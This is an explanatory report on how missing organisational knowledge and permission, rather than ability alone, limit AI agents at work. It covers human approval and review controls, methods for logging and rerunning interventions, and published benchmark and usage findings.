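# How organisational context and human approval limit what autonomous AI agents can do at work

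## What an agent needs from an organisation besides ability

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. The model itself only takes in and produces text. To read a file, query a database or send a message, it needs a harness, the software that runs its actions, supplies its context and enforces its permissions. Each action the agent asks the harness to carry out, such as running a command, is a tool call. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code for live products. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents by their loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, which lets them change course when a step fails.

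*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder the agent is working in. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

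The model's information about a company therefore comes only from whatever its training data happened to include, what the harness puts in the prompt, and what tool calls return. Actions also take effect only when the harness runs them, so the harness is a convenient place to pause for human approval.

### An invented example: the unused column

In a hypothetical example, an engineer at a payments company asks an agent to delete a database column that the payment service no longer uses. A column is one field, such as a fee code, that the database stores for every payment. The agent searches the shared code, finds nothing that reads the column, writes the command to remove it and runs the automated tests, which pass.

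However, the finance department produces a monthly report that still reads the column, and nobody has documented this. The report is in a separate reporting tool, outside the code that the agent searched, so the tests cannot catch the problem. The company also requires the database owner, the person responsible for that database, to approve any change to its schema (the arrangement of its tables and columns).

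The agent can easily do the task, since deleting a column takes one line of code. But it does not know that finance needs the column, and it does not have the right to delete it.

### Ability, context and permission

In this report, ability means being able to do the work correctly once the agent has the necessary information and the freedom to act. Organisational context means the facts, conventions, past decisions and lines of authority that someone inside an organisation uses to do a task properly. Permission is what the agent may do without asking anyone.

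Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, make a similar distinction between technical and organisational difficulty. A task is technically difficult if it stays hard when someone supplies the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. It is organisationally difficult if the worker has to find those things or get them from other people. Their example is a human resources employee who must work out staff service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these sources may conflict or be confidential. A complex engineering problem with a complete specification, by contrast, is technically difficult but organisationally easy. Barres and colleagues count both missing information and missing authority as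 organisational difficulties. The two are worth separating because they have different remedies. A colleague can supply a missing fact in a sentence, but an agent without permission to act still needs someone to grant it, even if it has all the relevant information.

Most published tests measure ability while holding organisational conditions fixed. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that 118 of them (23 percent) build any organisational condition into their tasks, environment or grading. Among benchmarks published in 2026, the share is 33 percent (42 of 129). A language model classified the benchmarks, two authors work for Mercor, a company whose business includes building evaluations, and the count covers what the tests contain, not how agents perform. Still, the finding is a reason to treat a high score as evidence about ability alone.

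An agent's permissions can change while its ability stays the same. *AuthorityLens* (2026) notes that Codex can be configured to ask for approval, have approvals handled automatically, or have full access, and recommends measuring authority for each configuration rather than for the agent as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. For example, if the agent at the payments company connects to the database with the engineer's password, and that password allows schema changes, the deletion will go through regardless of the company's written rules.

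### Four kinds of context

Some context is written down, such as the rule about schema changes, a design document, or a record of why the column exists. An agent with access can search for these. Other context is the current state of systems, such as which programs are running or who last read the column. Documents about this go out of date quickly, so the agent has to query the systems, and even then it can draw the wrong conclusion. If only the finance report reads the column and it last ran three weeks ago, a database log covering the past two weeks would show no readers.

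An agent also needs to know who has the authority to decide, and it needs tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down and may not be able to. Both are harder to hand over, for reasons that long predate AI.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central economic planning. Hayek wrote that the facts a planner would need exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces scattered among many people. He distinguished scientific knowledge from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is standing half idle or that a surplus stock could cover an interruption in supply. He held that this knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. In his view, others can benefit from it only if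 they leave the decision to the person who has it or make it with that person's active cooperation.

The finance analyst who runs the monthly report is like Hayek's "man on the spot". The company can have someone write down the analyst's knowledge for the agent, or it can bring the analyst into the decision. An approval step, where the agent's work waits until an authorised person says yes or no, is one way to bring people in, but it helps only if that person has the relevant knowledge. Hayek also saw that the person on the spot needs some information about the wider system as well as local knowledge. In a market, people get that information from prices, but an engineer can't learn from prices that the finance team uses a particular column.

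The comparison between an agent and a planning board is imperfect because an agent can read thousands of documents and query live systems far faster than a board could have gathered information in 1945. It can therefore collect some of what Hayek thought impossible to collect. But if nobody has recorded something, the agent can learn it only by asking someone who knows.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, went further and argued that people could not write down some of what they know even if they tried. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote. His first example was a cyclist who keeps his balance without knowing how. He applied the argument to intellectual skills too. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn to recognise it at the bedside, under a teacher. Polanyi explained that a skilled person relies on many small details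 while attending to the whole, and loses sight of the whole when focusing on the details. Instruction helps, but learners must work out the rest by their own effort.

Much of what companies call tacit knowledge is just unwritten. The finance analyst could explain the report in one sentence if anyone asked. The database owner's feeling that a column with that sort of name is probably used somewhere in finance is closer to what Polanyi meant, because the owner may often be right without being able to say how they know. A newcomer can learn the analyst's fact by asking, but picks up the owner's judgement from many examples, if at all. Language models also learn patterns that nobody has spelled out from examples, so Polanyi's argument does not put this sort of judgement beyond them in principle. But the relevant examples are inside the company, and often no one kept them.

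In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur described a team extending a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine) that another team had built. The new team had the full program text and extensive documentation. Yet in several major cases they proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, and they ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The original team spotted the mistakes at once and could offer simple solutions within the existing structure. This is one anecdote about people, and a current AI agent might read the documentation more thoroughly, but it shows that someone can have a document without grasping what it implies for a new problem. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, comparing them to newcomers whose technical skill cannot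 make up for missing context. Senior engineers then have to supply by hand what the agent cannot infer.

An agent needs to know who may decide, but the written record of this is often wrong or incomplete. Barres and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide that comes with a position or contract, and real authority, the effective control that comes partly from having the relevant knowledge. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that screens discount requests at a consumer goods company. The agent takes its permissions from the official table of roles, so it correctly blocks a newly appointed regional director. But it cannot recognise that the company relies on the judgement of someone else, who has no formal authority in the system. At the payments company, the database owner has formal authority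 over the column, but the finance analyst, who has none, knows the fact that ought to settle the matter.

### Approval, review and halting

People can control an agent's action before, during or after it happens. When an action needs approval, the harness holds the tool call until someone agrees. People can halt an agent that is already working by interrupting it, ending its process or withdrawing its access. In a review, someone inspects what the agent has done and corrects it.

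Whether a check counts as review or approval depends on the action being checked. Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. Colleagues check the change after it is written but before anyone merges it, so they are reviewing the writing and approving the merge.

Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, describes a programming agent with all three forms of control. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs commands. The user can press a key at any time to cancel a running tool call. The harness also saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can reverse the edit. These copies cover only files, and Anthropic warns that they cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases.

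Human approval before the agent deletes the column is the suitable control, although the agent has to wait for it. A reviewer who discovers the broken finance report at the end of the month can't reverse the damage unless the company kept a backup, and a halt works only if somebody is watching when the deletion happens.

People and automated checks (tests, rules or models that allow or block an action without a person) both make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. In an invented example, an agent attempts 980 harmless actions and 20 harmful ones. A check blocks 49 of the harmless actions and 16 of the harmful ones, and lets the other 4 harmful actions through. Its false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5 percent, and its false negative rate is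 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. Of the 65 actions it blocked, 49 were harmless, or about three in four. When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions blocked by even a fairly accurate check will be harmless.

### Levels of autonomy

How much of this control to keep is a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and treats it as separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a narrow task. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user.

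| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and directs the work | Calls on the agent, or approves each action it suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, requests changes, can pause the work |
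| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Says yes or no, and can set in advance what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and carries out everything | Reads the activity log and has an emergency off-switch |

At level 3, where the engineer is a consultant, an agent might ask who else uses the data in the column, and could learn about the finance report. At level 4, where the engineer is an approver, the agent asks for approval of a deletion it has already prepared. The engineer may then give permission without the context a consultant would also supply.

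The scheme is conceptual, has no experiments to support it, and fits organisations imperfectly. Its "user" is whoever made the request, but at the payments company the engineer makes the request, the database owner approves it and the finance department bears the consequences. The proposed measure of autonomy also fits poorly with the definition. Feng and colleagues would assign a level by the least user involvement an agent needs to pass a set of tasks, so an agent would move up simply by becoming more able.

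In discussing level 4, Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue entirely on its own with one that needs a person's approval to do it. A safety framework might class the fully autonomous agent as more dangerous, but they argue that the risks are similar if the other agent needs only a simple approval. The argument extends to an approver who says yes to everything. Such a person has a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100 percent, the same as having no approver, so the approval step adds only a delay and a record of who approved the action. What researchers call approval fatigue can make people inattentive enough to approve everything, but even a careful approver can miss nearly as much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what reviewers need if their approval is to offer real protection: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability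 to refuse or stop the action. A database owner who receives the request "delete unused column, all tests pass" may have the competence, time and power to refuse, and still approve the deletion because nothing in the request mentions finance.

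## Finding out whether ability, knowledge or permission holds the work back

Suppose the database owner at the payments company approves the deletion and the finance report breaks. The company could buy a more capable model, document which columns each report uses, or require finance to approve schema changes too. These remedies differ in cost, and a better model might make the same mistake. To find out which remedy it needs, an organisation can log each time a person steps in, label the cause, and test that label by rerunning the task with the missing fact or permission supplied.

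### Logging interventions

The log of human interventions should cover ordinary tasks picked at random over a few weeks, because people who try to recall an agent's failures mostly remember the dramatic ones. A person intervenes whenever they change what the agent does next, whether by answering a question, correcting a mistake, approving or refusing an action, interrupting, or taking over. Each entry should record the original request, what the agent had just done, what the person supplied, how long the person spent and how long the work was delayed. It should also record the model, the harness and the permissions in force, since changing any of them can alter the result.

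The sample should include several people's work, because a log kept by one cautious engineer could reflect the engineer more than the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use programming agents, found that the autonomy they reported giving varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. The respondents were volunteers and not a representative sample.

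Some requests for help never reach a person. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a group of agents that translated six programs from C to safe Rust. They raised 125 requests. A separate agent standing in for the user settled 96, and the user dealt with the other 29, at roughly five minutes each. The log should include the requests settled by the stand-in as well as those that reached the user, because without the stand-in a person would have had to answer all 125.

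### Labelling the cause

| Label | What the log shows | At the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The agent had the information and the freedom to act, and still got it wrong | The agent's command removes the wrong column |
| Missing knowledge | The person supplies a fact that the agent did not have | "Finance still reads that column" |
| Missing permission | The agent is ready to act and waits for approval, a password or access | The deletion waits for the database owner |
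| Changed wishes | The person now wants something different | The engineer decides to rename the column instead |

The hardest distinction is between a correction and a new fact, because people often supply both in one message. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of programming agents from recorded sessions, gives a usable rule. A message counts as pushback if the person points out a mistake, stops the agent, or changes direction because of what the agent did, but not if the person is adding information the agent could not have had. Whoever applies the rule must also write one sentence naming the words that decided it, and must not go by tone alone.

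Real sessions show why the agent's access to information matters when classifying a failure. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recorded programming sessions, the user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked. The field was available, so the failure is better labelled as a lack of ability than a lack of knowledge. In another, the user asked for an edit to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. This added no new information, which again suggests that ability was the problem.

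Preferences are harder to classify. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes agents that ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes "under $100", and users who didn't mention which brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent choosing another. Ignoring the price limit is an ability failure. The toothpaste case is one of missing knowledge if the user preferred that brand all along, and a changed wish if the preference came later. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) sorts mid-task messages into additions, revisions and retractions, but in its test the messages together always amount to the original task. Many apparent changes of mind likewise only complete or correct the request. It helps to ask the person whether they would have given the same instruction at the start if they had thought of it. If so, the problem is missing knowledge.

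Timeouts and pages that fail to load belong in a separate list of system faults. Two people should label the log independently, and the cases they disagree on are good ones to rerun.

In the translation project, 10 interventions clarified the task, 7 clarified the workflow or the user's non-negotiable requirements, and 6 corrected an agent that had gone off track. The published categories add up to 26 rather than 29, and this is a single project, but clarifications clearly outnumbered corrections.

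A lack of permission can also look like a lack of ability. Programmers often complain that agents leave duplicated code in place. Willison (2026) quotes documentation in which Anthropic recommends telling its model that it owns the code and that the design is up to it. In Anthropic's tests on small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in about 75 percent of runs with that sentence and in under 10 percent without it. The model was already able to do the work, so an organisation that treated the duplication as an ability problem might have bought a better model instead of adding the sentence.

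### Running the task again

Attributing a failure to ability, knowledge or permission is a guess until someone tests it. The test needs a copy of the relevant systems, disconnected from the live ones and restored to its state when the task began. The agent then repeats the task with one thing changed, such as being given a missing fact. Because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same instructions, it should run several times with the change and several times without. Five successes out of five with the fact, against one out of five without it, would be fairly good evidence that the fact mattered.

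The wording of the fact also matters. A colleague might have told the agent, "The monthly finance report reads this column." If the agent is instead told, "Do not delete this column," it has been given the answer, and its success shows only that it follows orders.

The payments company can test its two suspected causes separately and together. The results here are invented.

| Fact about finance supplied | Permission granted | What happens in the copy |
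|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent prepares the deletion and waits |
| Yes | No | The agent proposes changing the report first, and waits |
| No | Yes | The agent deletes the column and the report fails |
| Yes | Yes | The agent changes the report, checks that its totals still match, and deletes the column |

The agent finishes the job properly only when it has both knowledge and permission, so it had the ability but lacked the other two. Granting permission alone makes things worse. The copy must include the finance department's reporting tool, or the third run will seem to succeed for the same reason the automated tests passed. Even if missing permission holds up the work, that is not enough reason to grant it, because the wait may be worthwhile.

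Suppose the company logs 50 tasks. People step in on 28 of them, and the company labels each of those by the intervention that mattered most. In three, people had changed their minds about what they wanted, so these need no rerun. The company reruns the other 25 in the safe copy, first with the relevant facts, then with the permission, then with both.

| First label | Tasks | Ability, after rerun | Knowledge, after rerun | Permission, after rerun | Knowledge and permission, after rerun |
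|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing knowledge | 9 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing permission | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Changed wishes | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| No intervention | 22 | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 50 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

Before the reruns, lack of ability looked like the biggest problem, affecting 11 tasks. Afterwards, missing knowledge played a part in 12 tasks and lack of ability in 10. Four of the supposed ability failures went away once the agent had a fact that the person correcting it had taken for granted. The column task is in the missing permission row. The company noticed the wait for approval first, and learned about the finance report only when the agent broke it in the copy.

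Fifty tasks are too few to rank causes this close together. A share of 12 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 14 to 37 percent, and 10 in 50 with about 11 to 33 percent. The sample is still large enough to suggest that many interventions would remain if only the model improved. Counts can also mislead about delays, because a person may answer a factual question in five minutes while an approval waits over a weekend, so the log records both kinds of time.

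### The same test on published benchmarks

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this comparison on a much larger set of 300 programming and database tasks, removing or obscuring three to five necessary pieces of information in each. One database task, for instance, is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Four leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when information was missing and they could ask for it.

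The gap is so large partly because of how Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI built the test. They kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the missing information, and that at least one model could usually solve with it. We can therefore infer little from the figures about how often real tasks lack such facts. But the figures do show that an agent may fail to ask the right question even when it is free to ask.

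Agents also have to start work before they can find out everything they lack. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a database task, its questions uncovered 61 percent of the missing items if it could explore the database, but only 11 percent if it could just read the task. An organisation therefore cannot expect an agent to list everything it needs at the outset, and has to keep the log until the task ends.

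A newer benchmark also measures how much each missing fact matters. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated human operator held facts missing from the records, for example that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00, and answered only specific questions. Each plan receives a loss between 0, for the best possible plan, and 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. The value of a fact is then

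regret = the minimum, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the regret is zero and the agent didn't need to ask. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so not knowing it causes zero regret if the agent knows everything else. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, and not knowing it causes a regret of 0.093. Likewise, a fact in an intervention log counts as missing knowledge only if it changes what the agent should do.

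Four frontier models made first plans that were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98 percent of tasks when some facts were hidden from them, and on 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts from the start. The models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the hidden facts that changed the best plan and 32 to 41 percent of those that did not, so their questions were only slightly better than chance at finding the facts that mattered.

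Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent when an ordinary language model played the operator. A company that uses a language model to answer the agent's questions in its reruns may therefore overestimate how successful its agent would be with busy colleagues. In the sessions with people, a third of one agent's first plans were impossible to carry out, but after rejections and revisions the share fell to about 8 percent. The log should record the result of the first attempt separately, because the agent learns from a rejection alone that something is wrong.

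### Failures that nobody stopped

Some of the 22 invented tasks without an intervention may still have failed. Nobody would have intervened in the column deletion until the end of the month, and automated tests can miss problems that an experienced colleague would notice.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in a March 2026 study. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The benchmark's automated grader had passed 265 of these and failed the other 31, which METR included to check how often the grader rejects good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and either accepted it or asked for revisions.

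Reviewers also disagree about human work, so METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34 percent of its attempts accepted got an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models scored on average about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with about 35 points lower without it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

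The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they did not properly fix the problem, broke other code, or were poor in quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Ignoring a standard may reflect missing knowledge, while failing to fix the problem looks more like a lack of ability. But METR did not rerun the tasks after giving the agents the maintainers' knowledge, so its study can't separate these causes.

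The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger models. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems. An organisation can copy the blind review by having someone who knows the work inspect a sample of the tasks that nobody interrupted, with some human work mixed in as a baseline.

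### Why people and agents stop in everyday use

The largest published counts of interventions come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and used Anthropic's own model to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The table lists the common causes. The last column is an interpretation, not part of Anthropic's analysis.

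| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share of that group | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Missing knowledge or permission |
| Agent | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Missing knowledge |
| Agent | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Missing knowledge |
| Agent | To request credentials or access | 12% | Missing permission |
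| Agent | To get approval before acting | 11% | Missing permission |
| Person | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Missing knowledge or ability |
| Person | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Ability or system fault |
| Person | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% | None |
| Person | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% | None, or missing permission |
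| Person | To change the requirements | 5% | Changed wishes |

On this reading, missing permission accounts for at least 23 percent of the agent's own stops, and few interruptions happen because people changed their minds about what they wanted. But the most common category of reasons for interrupting combines missing context with corrections, and an organisation needs to separate the two before it decides what to fix. Anthropic could not inspect the sessions by hand for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the company can easily split the category.

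Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took to suggest that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements had contributed, as well as the models' ability.

Anthropic's 45-minute figure is not directly comparable with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR measures how long a human would need for a task, while Anthropic measures how long the agent ran. An agent that finishes a five-hour human task in ten minutes adds a ten-minute turn to Anthropic's data, and one that waits an hour for a slow test adds an hour. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences,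 whereas a Claude Code turn ends as soon as the agent asks a question. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures are not directly comparable, yet concludes that together they suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That may be true, but the difference between the two figures is not evidence for it.

Users intervene differently as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. A company whose interruptions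 double in six months should therefore check whether its staff now supervise differently before it blames the agent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded uncertain ones. The figure doesn't distinguish a one-word approval from an hour spent correcting the agent's work, so it doesn't show whether the agents lacked ability, knowledge or permission.

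Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished. The agent made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These shares show only who made the decisions, and the agent might have planned more if its users had let it.

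The user's knowledge of the subject seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the month-end case it mishandles. When the classifier rated the user a novice, 15 percent of sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind, value and subject, but its classifiers judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert. The pattern is consistent with missing knowledge holding back novices' sessions, but only rerunning them with the expert's facts supplied could confirm it.

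### Will abler models still lack context?

An organisation that finds missing knowledge in its log has to decide whether to supply it or wait for better models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a well-known case for expecting the problem to last in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, written after he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools with language models for his own production work. He argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that a language model does not improve with experience in this way. A user can keep rewriting the model's instructions, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next.

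Patel did see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became useful after he had corrected several paragraphs, but it lost everything it had learned about his taste when the session ended. He doubted that written summaries would preserve what a model learns this way outside software engineering, where so much of the work is already text. Even in programming, he found that Claude Code would undo an optimisation because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. In remarks quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he added that AI companies were training models in advance to use particular software. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that AI matching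 people in all areas could not be imminent if they were not.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the June essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and was less sceptical on many of the particular points. He wrote that, in his experience, once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, the matter is settled. This is a fair answer for a stable task, where somebody has to find the right instructions only once, but it is weaker where the facts keep changing. If finance adds a new report next month, the current instructions about the column will be out of date.

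The opposing view is that more capable models will find or infer what they need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides the strongest figures for this view, based on the company's own use of Claude Code. On the most open-ended tasks, those without a clear specification, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave the agent some text, access to the computing cluster and little else. The agent tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days of work Anthropic would normally expect.

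Anthropic's model judged these successes, and the company notes that changes in workload can affect the success rate in the short term. Its staff also choose which tasks to hand over. Even so, a 50-point rise would be hard to explain by the choice of judge alone, and OpenAI reports something similar. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has declined in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI calls this evidence anecdotal, but agents now seem to give researchers some of the help that colleagues used to give.

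Anthropic also tested whether models can infer a good next step from the context so far. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed models only the earlier work, and asked them what to do next. Another model, which was shown how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time, but these were all cases where the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

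Much of the disagreement arises because the missing fact is in different places. The cause of the crashing jobs was inside a system that the agent could query and experiment on, and the engineer had already granted access. Models should keep getting better at such cases as they become more capable. In the benchmarks by Trinh and colleagues and Tang and colleagues, only a person could supply the facts, and the models did badly because they asked too little or about the wrong things. Models may get better at this too. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for asking useful questions, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on.

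Whenever an agent lacks a fact it needs, the organisation can record whether that fact was in a document the agent could open, in a live system, in a place the agent had no access to, or only in someone's head. It can then rerun the same tasks each time it adopts a new model. If the new model succeeds without being given the missing facts, it has found or inferred them, and there is less reason to write them down. Anthropic proposes a similar test across all its users. If users' expertise comes to matter less for success, models may be starting to supply the judgement that people now bring.

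The problem Patel raises would appear in the log as repeated questions. An agent might learn to ask the finance analyst about the column before deleting it, which would protect this month's report. But the agents aren't retaining that knowledge if the analyst has to answer the same question every time an agent works on the payments database.

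## Writing organisational knowledge down for agents

If the finance analyst has to explain the monthly report to every new agent session, the company can write the explanation down where the harness will find it. The ways of doing this differ mainly in when the text enters the model's prompt. The timing matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If the harness loads the text at the start of every session, the text is always available but takes up room even when it is irrelevant. Letting the agent fetch the text saves that room until the text is needed, but the agent has to realise that it needs it. For example, an agent that believes a column is unused has little reason to look up finance reports.

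### Files written for agents

A context file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads when it starts work. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a company's IT department can install one for everyone, a team can keep one with its shared code, and each user can keep one for personal preferences. Context files suit short facts and rules that apply to nearly every task, such as the command that runs the tests. It is less certain whether they improve results. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness from general-purpose files in three Python projects.

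Long context files cause problems too. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code. The team first put its guidance into one large AGENTS.md file. This left less room in the agent's context for the task and the relevant documents, and when rules went out of date, the agent could not tell which ones still held. The team replaced the file with one of about 100 lines that mostly tells the agent where to look, and moved the design documents, product specifications and plans into a folder beside the code.

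A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, headed by a name and a short description. The harness normally shows the model only the name and description, and loads the instructions when a task calls for them. Skills suit procedures with several steps that come up only occasionally, such as changing a database schema. The description affects whether the agent opens the skill when it is needed. If it mentions only "database migrations", an agent asked to tidy up an unused column may never open the skill.

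A subagent definition describes a specialised agent that can take on part of the main agent's work. The subagent has its own context window and returns only its result, whereas a skill adds text to the main agent's window. A separate window is useful for a long search, such as reading hundreds of report definitions to find the few that use a column. But the subagent doesn't have the information the main agent has found unless the main agent passes it on, and the main agent doesn't receive anything the subagent leaves out of its result.

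Records of past decisions explain why things are as they are. Code shows what programmers chose, but rarely what they rejected or why. For complex work, Lopopolo's team kept plans with a log of decisions in the repository, the shared store that holds a project's code and history. Such a log might have kept Claude Code from undoing Patel's optimisation. The agent opens these records only when it needs them, so they take up little room. The main drawback is that people have to write them when they make the decision, while the reasons still seem too obvious to record.

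### Search, graphs and live systems

Most company documents were written for people, but an agent can search them as they are. Typically, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages closest in meaning to the agent's query, and the harness adds them to the prompt. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about the company's data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*, the agent searches Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages for product launches, technical incidents and official metric definitions.

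Search covers a lot of material with little effort, but it finds passages that resemble the query, and some of these will be abandoned drafts or contradict each other. It can also miss a document that uses different words. If the finance department calls the fee code "the surcharge line", a search for the column's name may not find the department's notes.

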